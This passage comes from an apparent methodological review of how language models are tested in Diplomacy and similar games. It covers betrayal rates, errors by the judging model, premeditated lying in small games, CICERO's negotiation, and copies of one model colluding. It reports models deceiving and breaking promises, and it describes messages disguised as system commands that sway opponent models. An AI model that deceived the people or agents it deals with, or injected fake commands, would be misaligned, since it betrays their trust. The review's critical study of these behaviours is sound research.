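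The defence column is better evidence of treachery than the support column, because breaking a non-aggression pact normally means ordering an attack or helping another player attack. Kimi K2 broke 49.3% of its non-aggression promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 18.9%. The four models differ much less on support, where rates range from 65.8% to 76.0%, which would make sense if they all struggled with support orders.

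A researcher could settle most of this with logs that the harness already produces. For each broken promise of support, the logs would show whether the promised order was legal, whether the model tried to write it, and what the unit did instead. The researcher could also replay the same turn many times, with and without the promise in the model's notes. If Italy supports France in 30% of the replays with the promise and 28% without it, the promise had almost no effect on Italy's orders, and it makes little sense to talk about Italy keeping or breaking it.

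### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a model makes 100 promises and really breaks 20 of them, and the judge is right 84% of the time about kept and broken promises alike. The judge correctly flags about 17 of the 20 broken promises. It also wrongly flags 16% of the 80 kept ones, which is about 13. It therefore reports a betrayal rate of about 30%, and more than two in five of the betrayals it reports never happened. In general,

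reported rate = true rate × accuracy + (1 − true rate) × (1 − accuracy)

| True betrayal rate | Rate reported by a judge who is 84% accurate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 70% |

Errors of this kind pull every rate towards 50%, so they make honest models look more treacherous than they are and make models look more alike. If the formula applied to the published rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 35.2% would correspond to a true rate of about 28%, while Kimi K2's 51.2% would hardly change, so the real difference between them would be larger than reported. This conclusion holds only if the judge makes the same errors for both models. If one model writes vaguer messages, the judge's errors could create a difference where none exists.

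The 84% figure from Duffy and colleagues measures consistency rather than accuracy. They had GPT-4o label 50 messages at three settings of its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and found that the three sets of labels agreed 84% of the time. They used no human labels. If the three runs made independent errors and 84% is how often two of them agreed, each would have been right about 91% of the time. But three runs of one model are likely to share mistakes. For example, if GPT-4o always mislabeled "Let's" as a promise, the three runs would agree on the wrong label.

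Duffy and colleagues also give Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where zero is chance level and one is perfect agreement. Their value of 0.5 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on 68% of the messages, as happens when about 80% of the messages get the same label. The judges got halfway from there to perfect agreement, which is moderate at best. The check also seems to cover only the first step, finding promises in messages, and not how well the second judge reads orders.

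A single correction for the judge's errors won't work for every type of promise. A judge with a 16% false-alarm rate would report at least 16% betrayal, even for a model that never broke a promise, but the tracker's published figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash's promises of neutrality is only 10.4%. The judge must be more than 84% accurate on those promises, and it may well be less accurate on others. Two people could label a few dozen promises of each type by hand to get separate error rates for kept and broken promises.

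Language models may be especially prone to false alarms. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) tests ways of detecting deception in human Diplomacy games and finds that a language model flagged many truthful messages as deceptive. The paper's own method translates each proposed deal into orders, uses a Diplomacy program to estimate who would gain from them, and examines offers that seem too good to be true more closely. This was more precise than asking a language model, though spotting a lie in advance is a different task from checking a promise against orders.

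### Separating the plan from the announcement

You can't tell from messages and orders alone when a player decided to cheat. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigates this with a simple game that five agents play for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first writes a private plan, with the action it intends to take and what it will tell the others. The agents then announce their actions in turn, each hearing the announcements before its own. Finally, each agent secretly chooses its real action. After the round, everyone sees what the others did and rates their trustworthiness from one to five, and those ratings go into the next private plan.

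An agent breaks its commitment if its action differs from its announcement. Shi and colleagues call the break premeditated if the agent's private plan differed from the announcement and the agent followed the plan. They call it impulsive if the plan matched the announcement and only the action differed. Failed promises are much less of a problem here than in Diplomacy, since an action is only one word or a number from zero to five.

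They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and ran every combination of game and group 20 times. The table shows how often agents in groups of five copies of one model broke their announcements. The figures in brackets show how many of those breaks were premeditated.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: a shared bill rewards expensive orders | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
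| El Farol: a bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the commons: too much fishing ruins the lake | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma: everyone else loses if nobody volunteers | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public goods: contributions grow, but everyone shares them | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
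| Weakest link: the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3% (76%) | 0.0% | 25.0% (75%) |

In 13 of the 17 cases with any broken announcements, most of the breaks were premeditated. No model's rate of lying was stable across games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in the weakest-link game but broke most of them in the volunteer's dilemma. Llama 4 Maverick was the most honest of the three models in the fishing game and the least honest in all five other games.

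The diner's dilemma also shows why a broken announcement isn't necessarily a betrayal. Five diners split the bill equally. If all of them order the cheap dish, each ends up $3.00 ahead, and if all order the expensive one, each ends up $2.00 ahead. A lone diner who orders the expensive dish gets $6.80 and leaves the others with $1.80 each. GPT-5.2's and Llama's agents broke their announcements at nearly the same rate, but only GPT-5.2's agents cheated the other diners. They promised to order the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned $2.00 each. Llama's agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned $2.99 each on average.

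Honesty could also improve without cooperation improving. In the first round of the same game, all of Claude's agents broke their announcements. In the second round only 6% did, and the rate later varied between 12% and 28%. The agents kept ordering the expensive dish, so their earnings stayed at about $2.00 throughout, but they mostly stopped saying they would order something else.

### What a change of company did

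Shi and colleagues then put one or two agents running a different model into each group. In the diner's dilemma, the rate of deception changed a great deal. Each mixed group has two figures, one for when a single outsider announced first and one for when it announced last.

| Model | With four copies of itself | Alone among four GPT-5.2 | Alone among four Claude | Alone among four Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
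| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | – | 21% / 27% | 68% / 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | 44% / 58% | – | 55% / 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | 47% / 71% | 55% / 67% | – |

GPT-5.2 broke almost every announcement when playing with copies of itself, but only about a quarter when playing with Claudes. In the weakest-link game, Claude kept every announcement among its own copies but not in mixed groups. A single Claude among four GPT-5.2 agents broke 60% of its announcements when it spoke first and 13% when it spoke last. Part of that difference may be innocent, because an agent that announces first and then hears the others promise little effort has a good reason to reduce its own, and this still counts as a broken commitment.

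Llama did worst in mixed groups. When it spoke first as the only Llama among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned $0.82 a round to their $2.37. Among Claudes it earned $0.02 to their $2.62. It did even worse when it spoke last and could see everyone else's announcements. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments and adjusts to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

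The losses are clear, but that explanation is doubtful. When Llama played with copies of itself, it kept ordering the cheap dish even though the others announced the expensive one, so it can't simply have been following announcements. It also gave the GPT-5.2 agents average trust scores below two out of five, where one means that a player will definitely defect or lie. A simpler possibility is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce, and the other models benefit from that.

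### Can private reasoning show intent?

The case for using private reasoning is that it is the only part of the record that bears directly on intent, and that it often predicts what the model does. If a model writes that it will promise to order the cheap dish to gain trust and then order the expensive one, and it does so, it would be strange to call the broken promise a mistake.

But the experiment encourages that match. The planning prompt asks the model separately what it intends to do and what it will say, which suggests that the two may differ. The prompt for the final action then shows the model its private plan again, so some of the consistency between plan and action may come from the model following its written plan. Duffy and colleagues' diary prompt has a similar problem, since it asks each model whether it intends to keep its agreements. Their promise tracker, as they describe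 it, doesn't use the answers. Comparing those answers with the orders would be an easy way to separate bad faith from honest failure.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, by some of the same researchers, gives almost the opposite explanation for why models break their word. The researchers assigned the announcements, and the models only chose whether to honour them. Nine models broke 56.6% of the announcements on average. A model judge read the reasoning behind 20,428 of these breaks and, in most cases, found little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise. An announcement written by someone else is a weak promise, and the two studies used different models, so their results don't contradict each other. But requiring a model to write a plan makes it more likely to appear to be scheming.

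*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a follow-up by the same group (Shi, Zhang and colleagues), tests this directly. Agents running GPT-5.4 gathered resources in a simulated settlement and could talk freely or say nothing. Their prompts didn't mention deception or strategy, but they still deceived each other, in 28.65% of messages when their goals were fully aligned and in 21.65% when they were competing. Planned deception mostly meant withholding information, and between 61% and 93% of the rounds with a deceptive plan contained no deceptive message. In the earlier experiment, every agent had to announce something in every round, so an agent with something to hide had little choice but to lie.

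A diary that contains no plan to deceive is therefore poor evidence of honesty, although a written plan is fairly good evidence of bad faith. Before invading Italy in the game described above, Kimi K2 wrote in its diary that its army in Tuscany "is positioned to threaten Italy". The quoted entry doesn't mention the agreement of 1906. The model may have planned the betrayal for over a year, or the agreement may no longer have been in its notes.

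Researchers can test how much the written plan matters by changing it. If they replace a plan to cheat with a plan to cooperate and the model still cheats, the text wasn't guiding the action. Researchers can also look inside the model. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports the argument that checking outputs with another model can't reveal what a model knows but doesn't express. *Among Us*, a study based on the party game of that name, used simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to pick out deceptive statements without reading the model's reasoning. The classifiers scored over 95% on a measure where 50% is guessing and 100% means that every deceptive statement ranks above every honest one. Such methods need access to the model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models.

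### Lying where the rules allow it

Every set up its contest partly as a test of honesty, but its description of the game calls cooperation and betrayal "equally valid strategies". Bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar, and everyone at a Diplomacy table knows that promises aren't binding. The prompts usually tell the model to win as well. On this view, a model that betrays its ally is doing what it was told, and one that refuses to may simply be a weak player. The results from *When Agents Lie* support this view. If the same model's rate ranges from 0% to over 60% depending on which small game it plays, its rate in Diplomacy is unlikely to be much of a guide to how it will treat a customer. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

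The other side can point out that models behave differently under identical rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 had the same seat and the same instructions, yet one broke non-aggression promises more than twice as often as the other. The difference must come from the models, even if only from how literally they follow an order to win. The line between games and ordinary work is also not always sharp. An agent that has to get the lowest price from a supplier also has an opponent, a goal and perhaps no explicit instruction about lying. If the situation in Diplomacy leads a model to treat deceit as acceptable, a price negotiation could do the same.

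The classifiers in *Among Us* offer some support for a link. They were trained on text in which a model was told to pretend to be dishonest, and they still recognised lies told in the game, so the two kinds of deceit produce similar patterns inside the model. But both are a kind of acting, and the result doesn't show that a model that lies readily in a game will lie readily to its user.

A model's honesty towards users is better tested directly. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, study whether agents carrying out tasks for a user deceive that user, much as employees sometimes lie to a boss to look good or avoid punishment. Unlike a Diplomacy player, the user hasn't agreed to a game whose rules allow deception. Betrayal rates from Diplomacy would be a useful warning if the models that broke the most non-aggression pacts also misled their users most often.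 Without that comparison, the rates are evidence only of how a model plays when it is told to win.

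## Telling good negotiation from good orders

A player can win at Diplomacy while negotiating badly. If France has armies in both Burgundy and Ruhr, it can drive a lone German army out of Munich by itself, and the board then looks much as it would if France had persuaded Italy to support the attack. Scoring rules count centres, wins and years survived, so a high score can come from good negotiation, good orders or both. To credit a model with negotiating skill, an evaluator has to separate the two.

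### What CICERO's wins came from

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to separate CICERO's skill at negotiation from its skill at choosing orders. They ran 24 games, in which CICERO held 99 seats in total and people held 69, and collected 27,665 messages. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, and games typically ended after 14 movement turns. Unlike Meta, the researchers told the human players beforehand that a program was playing.

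Before each round of talks, the human players entered the orders they planned to give. For CICERO, the researchers logged the plan its dialogue model worked from. They then used a parser, a program that turns sentences into structured statements, to pick out the moves each message promised or proposed, and compared these with the final orders. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden but goes elsewhere, it has broken a commitment. If Germany planned to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden after England suggests it, England has persuaded Germany.

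| | CICERO to people | People to CICERO | People to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that worked | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |
| Messages the sender marked as a lie | – | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Messages the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | – | 7.1% |

The third row shows the number of lies divided by the number of messages to that kind of recipient. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both lie counts by all human messages, which gives 3.7% and 0.6% and makes people look more selective about whom they lie to.

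CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. This overstates its advantage, because it held about four of the seven seats in each game and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. But 20 wins is far more than luck would normally produce. CICERO also averaged more centres than people did in every seat, from 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

Human players persuaded each other to change a move about twice as often per attempt as CICERO persuaded them. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO wins through strategy and hasn't mastered communication.

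The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half is less certain. The human players may have turned down CICERO's proposals because a program was making them, not because the proposals were badly argued. They knew a program was present, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which seats it held. They suspected CICERO's messages of being lies twice as often as each other's, although CICERO broke fewer commitments per message. Testing the arguments alone would have required hiding who was writing.

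The finding that people are more deceptive than CICERO also depends on whether deception is counted per message or per seat. CICERO sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107, but they broke nearly the same number of commitments per seat in a game, about 1.3 for CICERO and 1.4 for people. When the researchers checked the detector on a sample of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real, though it did better on persuasion (81%). The per-message rates can't be compared with the betrayal rates of 35% to 51% that Duffy and colleagues found for newer models, because those are shares of promises.

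Jonathan May, one of the researchers, goes further in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, calling what CICERO says during a game "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing". The team's own counts don't really support that. If CICERO's messages had little to do with its moves, it should have broken more commitments than people did, unless most of its messages contained no commitments.

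### Does CICERO need its messages?

Wongkamjan and colleagues also changed CICERO's messages without changing its planner. In 180 games among seven copies of CICERO, three copies could send messages and four could not. In a third of the games, the three wrote normally. In another third, only their messages about moves got through. In the rest, the software replaced each message with a random one from an old game, with the same sender, recipient and year.

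The best of the three conditions let through only messages about moves. It added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Sensible messages therefore helped these copies very little, if at all, and the country they played mattered far more.

This is the strongest evidence that CICERO's results come mainly from its orders, but it comes from copies of CICERO playing each other. One copy can predict another fairly well without messages, since both choose orders in the same way. Messages should help more between players who don't know each other's habits. The interval is also consistent with a gain of almost one centre, which would matter when the average player has fewer than five.

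### Silence, swaps and replays

There are several other ways to pull talk and orders apart, and each needs an assumption that may be false.

| Test | What the researcher changes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Silence everyone | Nobody can send messages | The model writes orders equally well in both versions of the game |
| Silence one player | One player can't send messages; the others can | The others don't pick on the silent player |
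| Swap | One model writes the messages and another writes the orders | Two models can share a seat about as well as one can fill it |
| Replay | The same turn starts again from the same board, with different messages | That turn is typical, and the messages take effect quickly |

Silencing every player is the easiest test to run, since the harness only has to skip the negotiation rounds. But this also shortens the prompt, and models make more mistakes with orders as the prompt grows, so a model that does better without negotiation may do so only because it has less to read.

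The effect of allowing negotiation can be hard to interpret. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a set of planning and social games for language models, OpenAI's o1 held far fewer centres when negotiation was allowed, while DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant difference. *SPIN-Bench* suggests that intense social interaction disrupts a model's planning. Another possible explanation is that negotiation lets weaker players agree to attack the strongest one, so a good planner could end up with fewer centres without planning or negotiating any worse.

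Silencing one player, as in Cooperate to Compete, measures how much being able to talk helps that player. It can't show whether the player negotiates well, because even a poor negotiator may do better than a player who can't answer an accusation.

Having one model write the messages and another write the orders comes closer to measuring what most people mean by negotiating skill. Suppose model A averages 40 points and model B averages 34. The pair scores 39 when B writes the messages and A writes the orders, and 35 when they switch jobs. Five of the six points between A and B would then come from the orders and one from the messages. This calculation holds only if the two models coordinate. If A's messages promise Italy support that B never orders, the pair will get a reputation for lying that neither model would have earned alone. The model writing the orders therefore has to read the conversation,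 and the one writing the messages has to know the plan.

### CICERO as an adviser

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that resembles a swap between CICERO and people. Forty-one people played in twelve games. Each turn, the software randomly gave each person CICERO's suggested orders, its suggested messages, both, or neither.

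Players gained the most supply centres on turns when they received both suggested orders and suggested messages, and somewhat fewer when they received only orders. Their results were worse when they received only messages. This fits the idea that CICERO's strength is in its orders. Because the advice was assigned at random, the result is better evidence than a comparison of players who chose their own advice.

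However, the researchers randomized which advice players were offered, not which advice they followed. Newcomers to Diplomacy accepted 32.6% of the suggested orders but only 6.3% of the suggested messages, and experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. The message advice might have done badly because the messages were poor, or because hardly anyone sent them and reading them used up the ten minutes. The effects are also tiny, as a turn without advice reduced a player's centre count by only about 0.05. And a message that wins an ally in spring 1902 may gain the player centres in 1904, by which time the software has changed the kind of advice the player gets several times.

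### How much messages could reveal

Players can use messages to find out what the others are going to do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* gives an idea of how much there is to find out. In games without messages, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on Diplomacy records predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it was given everyone's orders, and 20.8% of the time when it was given only one player's.

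Honest and specific messages could in principle close much of that gap. A researcher could test whether they do by adding the players' messages to the model's prompt. The test would need a control with blank messages, because changing a prompt's length or layout can by itself alter a model's predictions.

### One significant gap and one that isn't

Duffy and colleagues used games without messages to compare the two best models in their 2025 benchmark, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. With messages, o3 averaged 41.2 and Kimi K2 40.6. Opponents also thought better of o3, and kept rating it as relatively friendly even when it had a large army, which usually makes a player unpopular.

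The researchers wondered whether these good relations were holding o3 back by making it less likely to take centres from friendly powers. When they reran the benchmark without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points (p = 0.79) with messages. Duffy and colleagues describe o3 as significantly stronger when negotiated obligations don't constrain it.

The two p-values don't show that. The first is evidence that o3 beats Kimi K2 in silence. The second means that the games with messages can't show which model is better, which is different from showing that the two are equal. To claim that messages shrink o3's lead, one has to test the change in the lead:

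change = 3.1 − 0.65 = 2.45 points

The p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 points for the lead in silence and 2.4 for the lead with messages. (A standard error is roughly how far a result would typically land from the truth if someone repeated the experiment.) The standard error of the change combines them:

√(1.3² + 2.4²) ≈ 2.7 points

The change is therefore smaller than its standard error, with a p-value of about 0.4. The 95% interval for o3's lead with messages runs from about −4 to 5.4 points, which includes 3.1, so the lead may have been the same in both versions. If the scores kept varying this much, an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size would require about 200 games per model in each version, instead of 20.

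Even a real change would have more than one possible explanation. o3 might spare its friends, or Kimi K2 might be the better negotiator and use the talks to make up for weaker orders. These explanations lead to nearly opposite conclusions, and the size of the lead can't distinguish them. Counting how often each model attacked a power it had labelled a friend or an ally would help, and the harness already stores those labels.

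### Six ways to plead with an enemy

To study persuasion, Duffy and colleagues kept the position fixed and changed only the method. They set up a board in spring 1920 on which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve its standing in one round of talks. They also specified a method in the prompt: reason, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a message disguised as a system command. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini each played Turkey, with 20 trials per method. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Turkey succeeded if a power changed its label for Turkey from "enemy" to anything friendlier.

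The fake command worked best, succeeding 31% of the time and moving the labels more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. Lies succeeded 11% of the time. Apologies also worked much better than reason, empathy or fairness, which had almost no effect. GPT-4.1 mini had no success with any method except the fake command.

Turkey's position was the same in every trial, so better orders can't explain why one method beat another. This makes the study a cleaner test of negotiation than any comparison of final scores. But it counts changes in how other powers label Turkey, not changes in their orders, and a power that relabels Turkey from "enemy" to "unfriendly" may still attack it on the same turn. Support for Turkey's units, or one fewer army on its border, would be more convincing evidence of persuasion.

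The messages were also tested on only one audience, Mistral-Small, a small model from 2025. It gave way to apologies and lies more readily than to arguments, but this doesn't show that models in general do, let alone people. Duffy and colleagues also caution that the results may not carry over to other models. The samples are too small for the order of the weaker methods to mean much, since two successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 30%. Each method was also only an instruction, so if a model told to use reason writes a weak argument, the failure is counted against reason.

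The fake command worked because the recipient mistook another player's text for an instruction it had to obey, which is a security problem. In an ordinary Diplomacy benchmark, a model that discovered this trick would gain allies and appear to be a very skilled negotiator. Researchers should search the messages for such commands before crediting a model with persuasion.

### What successful players write

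*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, a Carnegie Mellon study from December 2025, examines the messages in 4,000 games between people on the website webDiplomacy. The researchers used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to mark each message for eight negotiation tactics. They then compared a player's use of each tactic with the number of centres the player gained or lost that year.

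| Tactic | What the message contains | Correlation with centres gained |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | Plans and goals for moves | 0.24 |
| Rapport | Trust and mutual understanding | 0.20 |
| Sharing information | What a third player did or said | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | Speculation, or reasons for a move | 0.18 |
| Apology | Regret about past moves | 0.18 |
| Compliment | Praise for the recipient or their moves | 0.15 |
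| Reassurance | Comfort about the recipient's position | 0.15 |
| Personal thoughts | The writer's opinions or feelings | 0.13 |

All eight correlations are positive but weak, though with so many games they are far larger than chance would likely produce. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so talk about moves accounts for less than 6% of the variation in centres gained, and personal thoughts for less than 2%. When the researchers used the tactics and message lengths together to predict whether a player would gain centres, they were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

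The table is a poor basis for advice because players who write more use more of every tactic, so it may largely show that active players do better. When the researchers accounted for message length, the associations with doing well turned negative for reassurance, sharing information and personal thoughts, but stayed positive for rapport and talk about moves. They conclude that logic and credibility work best and that players distrust appeals to emotion. That conflicts with their own categories, which class rapport as an emotional tactic and sharing information as a credibility tactic. The adjusted figures are also hard to interpret individually, since the analysis lets the effect of each tactic vary with message length.

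A good position can produce good messages, too. If France is about to take Munich, it has moves to discuss and something to offer Italy, but if it's about to lose Paris, it has little to offer and may get no reply. The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing eventual winners and losers who held the same number of centres. Winners still used more tactics, most clearly at five and six centres. But two players with five centres can be in very different positions, one with a quiet border and the other surrounded.

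Skill at writing orders could also explain the correlations between negotiation tactics and success. The tactic most closely correlated with success is also the one that depends most on reading the board. To propose a joint attack on Munich, a player first has to notice that it would work, and a player who notices such things would probably gain centres even with less negotiation. The correlations therefore don't show whether the talk helped.

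### How models write

The researchers then gave three small models 1,000 moments from the same human games and had each model reply to another player's last message. The judge marked the models' tactics in the same way. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was furthest from it, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three differed from people in their use of reassurance and personal thoughts. People also hedged, teased each other and admitted they were undecided, while the models mostly announced plans in a confident, formal tone.

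Further training on 18,420 human messages, all from players who were gaining centres, brought the models' style closer to people's. The researchers didn't test whether this helped the models win more games. It might not, because two of the human habits the models lacked, reassurance and sharing personal thoughts, were associated with slightly worse results after accounting for length. The models were also small, so the comparison is a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 write.

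### Getting stronger without a word

Training that involves no messages can greatly change a player's strength. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) took an existing language model and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on examples from no-press Diplomacy. They also had it choose one unit's order at a time, with the orders already chosen in the prompt, so it never had to pick from all the possible combinations at once.

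Two changes, fine-tuning and choosing one order at a time, were tested by having the model play alone against six copies of DipNet, the 2019 program that imitates human players. An equal player would average 14.3% under sum-of-squares scoring. The model scored 0.2% with neither change, 0.8% with fine-tuning alone, 9.9% when it chose one order at a time without fine-tuning, and 29.4% with both changes. A model can therefore go from almost nothing to about twice an equal share without sending a message. If two models in a full-press contest differ by that much, their orders alone could explain the gap, and neither is necessarily the better negotiator.

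Xu and colleagues also report that DipLLM beats CICERO with 1.5% as much training data, a figure based partly on an estimate from CICERO's computing power. In games among five programs, DipLLM scored 23.0% and CICERO 20.8%. But the players exchanged no messages in any of these games, and CICERO played the main comparison without its planner's usual search. In a separate test with the search switched on, DipLLM still did better than an equal player would. These results don't show which program would win a game with negotiation, since DipLLM doesn't negotiate.

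*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent built on an unchanged language model, GPT-4 in the main version. The agent prompts the model to judge other players, set goals, negotiate and recall similar situations from earlier games. It collects those memories by playing against itself.

The Richelieu paper swaps the terms "press" and "no-press" when describing its setup, so readers have to check which results involve talking. Richelieu came out clearly ahead of six earlier programs in a comparison played without messages. Its matches against CICERO alone, and against a simpler language-model agent called AutoGPT, allowed messages.

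Richelieu's lead over CICERO was small when players could exchange messages. In games with four Richelieus and three CICEROs, each Richelieu won 6.8% of the time and each CICERO 6.0%. With three Richelieus and four CICEROs, the figures were 6.7% and 6.1%. Guan and colleagues say they typically play 1,000 games per match, and if they did so here, gaps of this size could easily be luck. The evidence that Richelieu is ahead is stronger if one also counts drawn games in which a player finished with the most centres. Richelieu then leads by 15.5% to 12.9% in one arrangement and by 15.0% to 13.1% in the other.

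Guan and colleagues also tested the agent against CICERO in games with messages, adding its parts one at a time. A loss here means the player was eliminated or another power won.

| Parts in use | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| + judging other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| + setting goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| + negotiation steps | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| + memory of earlier situations | 5.2% | 48.7% |
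| + practice against itself | 6.7% | 44.4% |

The negotiation steps added only half a percentage point to the win rate, much less than setting goals or practising. They cut losses by eight points, so they seem to have helped Richelieu survive more than win. That gain doesn't come purely from talking well, because in these steps the model judges whether the other player is lying and what that player really wants, and it also uses those judgements to choose its orders. If Richelieu sent the same messages but ignored the judgements when moving its armies, it might lose much of the benefit.

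## Choosing the opponents: copies of one model or a mixed table

Richelieu and CICERO played each other in games with three or four copies of each program. Their win rates therefore depend on how well each program cooperates with its own copies, as well as on which is stronger. Any game with more than two players has this problem. When Italy supports France into Munich, France's result depends partly on which model the researcher chose to play Italy.

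Researchers fill the seven seats in one of three ways. In self-play, copies of one model hold every seat. In other experiments, the tested model holds one seat and the same opponents hold the other six in every game. At a mixed table, different models hold different seats, and researchers calculate ratings from the results of many games.

| Design | What it measures | What it hides | Cost of 20 games with o3, at 2025 prices |
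|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | How a group of copies behaves, and how unequal the seats are | Whether the model is better than any other | About $1,700 |
| One model among fixed opponents | How models compare against the same opposition | How they would do against anybody else | $250 |
| Mixed table | Relative strength within one pool of models | How far the ranking depends on that pool | Up to about $1,700, but each game tests seven models |

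Duffy and colleagues published the $250 figure, and the other two are estimates. A game with small models in every seat cost them about 75 cents, so nearly all of the $250 went to o3's seat, and filling all seven seats with o3 would have cost almost seven times as much.

### Copies among themselves

In ordinary Diplomacy, self-play can't show whether a model is good. Under sum-of-squares scoring, seven copies always share 100% of the points, so they average 14.3% however well or badly they play. The average reflects how well the model plays only if all the players can do well together, as in Welfare Diplomacy.

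*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) used both self-play and a mixed tournament to test models in a game where players make binding trades, run factories and bid for assets. Self-play measured how much wealth a group of copies could create, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview were among the best at it. In the mixed tournament, a model could also lose ground by overpaying at auction or accepting a bad offer from a different model. Feng and colleagues describe the two sets of results as related but not identical. That is plausible, but the tournament had only 20 games, too few to establish which models ranked differently in the two setups.

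Self-play is better suited to studying the game itself. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe contests run by the data-science platform Kaggle, including one at Werewolf. To check whether the two teams had equal chances, they had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats in 500 games under each set of rules. The villagers won 73.4% of games under the standard rules. After they restricted the Doctor's power to protect players, made tied votes harmless and rotated the speaking order, the villagers won 56.7%. The same method would show how unequal Diplomacy's seven powers are for a given model. Some variants are unequal from the start. In the Chinese variant from *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, for example, states begin with two to four units.

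Self-play can give a misleading picture of how a model will do against others. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran ten models through 22 social games and left self-play out of its tournament because a model's score depends on whom it plays. In one game, Resistance, players choose teams for missions and hidden spies try to sabotage them. GPT-5-mini was the best model on the honest side (Elo 1296) but ranked near the middle as a spy (1076). In self-play, its spies would always face the best spy-catchers in the pool and would probably win less often than they did against the other models. A model's honesty can also depend on the other players. GPT-5.2 broke almost every announcement when playing with copies of itself, but only about a quarter when playing with Claude models.

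Copies also share habits, which can look like skill at cooperating. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave groups of copies a quiz in which each copy's private notes held half the answers. The rules forbade sharing. All the copies could write on a common wiki, but it had no search function or page list, so a copy could read another's answer only by guessing the exact page title. The prompt did not identify the other players as copies. On average across five models, copies found and used a missing answer in 17% of possible cases in groups of two, 39% in groups of 16 and 56% in groups of 128.

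They did this largely by making the same first choice. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B chose the same title 64% of the time, and two copies of Qwen3-8B did so 30% of the time, but a mixed pair did so only 5% of the time. All eleven mixtures of these two models colluded less than the weighted average of the unmixed groups.

Diplomacy players can talk, so they have less need to guess each other's moves, but they still write their orders without seeing anyone else's. If copies of one model have the same first idea, that can help them coordinate, as when France and Italy both think of attacking Munich. It can also make them collide. If France and Germany both move to Belgium, neither gets in. Copies could therefore look either more cooperative or clumsier than the same model would when playing with other models.

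Recent evidence on how models play with unfamiliar partners is fairly reassuring. Programs trained by reinforcement learning used to score far worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested language models at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between, though this evidence is preliminary. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), game-playing policies generated by different coding agents mostly worked well together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest. Some mixed pairs still did worse than matched ones. However, Hanabi teammates all want the same thing, so these results are weak evidence about whether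 models would trust each other in a game with one winner.

### Six weak opponents

Duffy and colleagues avoided the problem of changing company by giving every model the same six Devstral-Small opponents. Their 2025 ranking was as follows.
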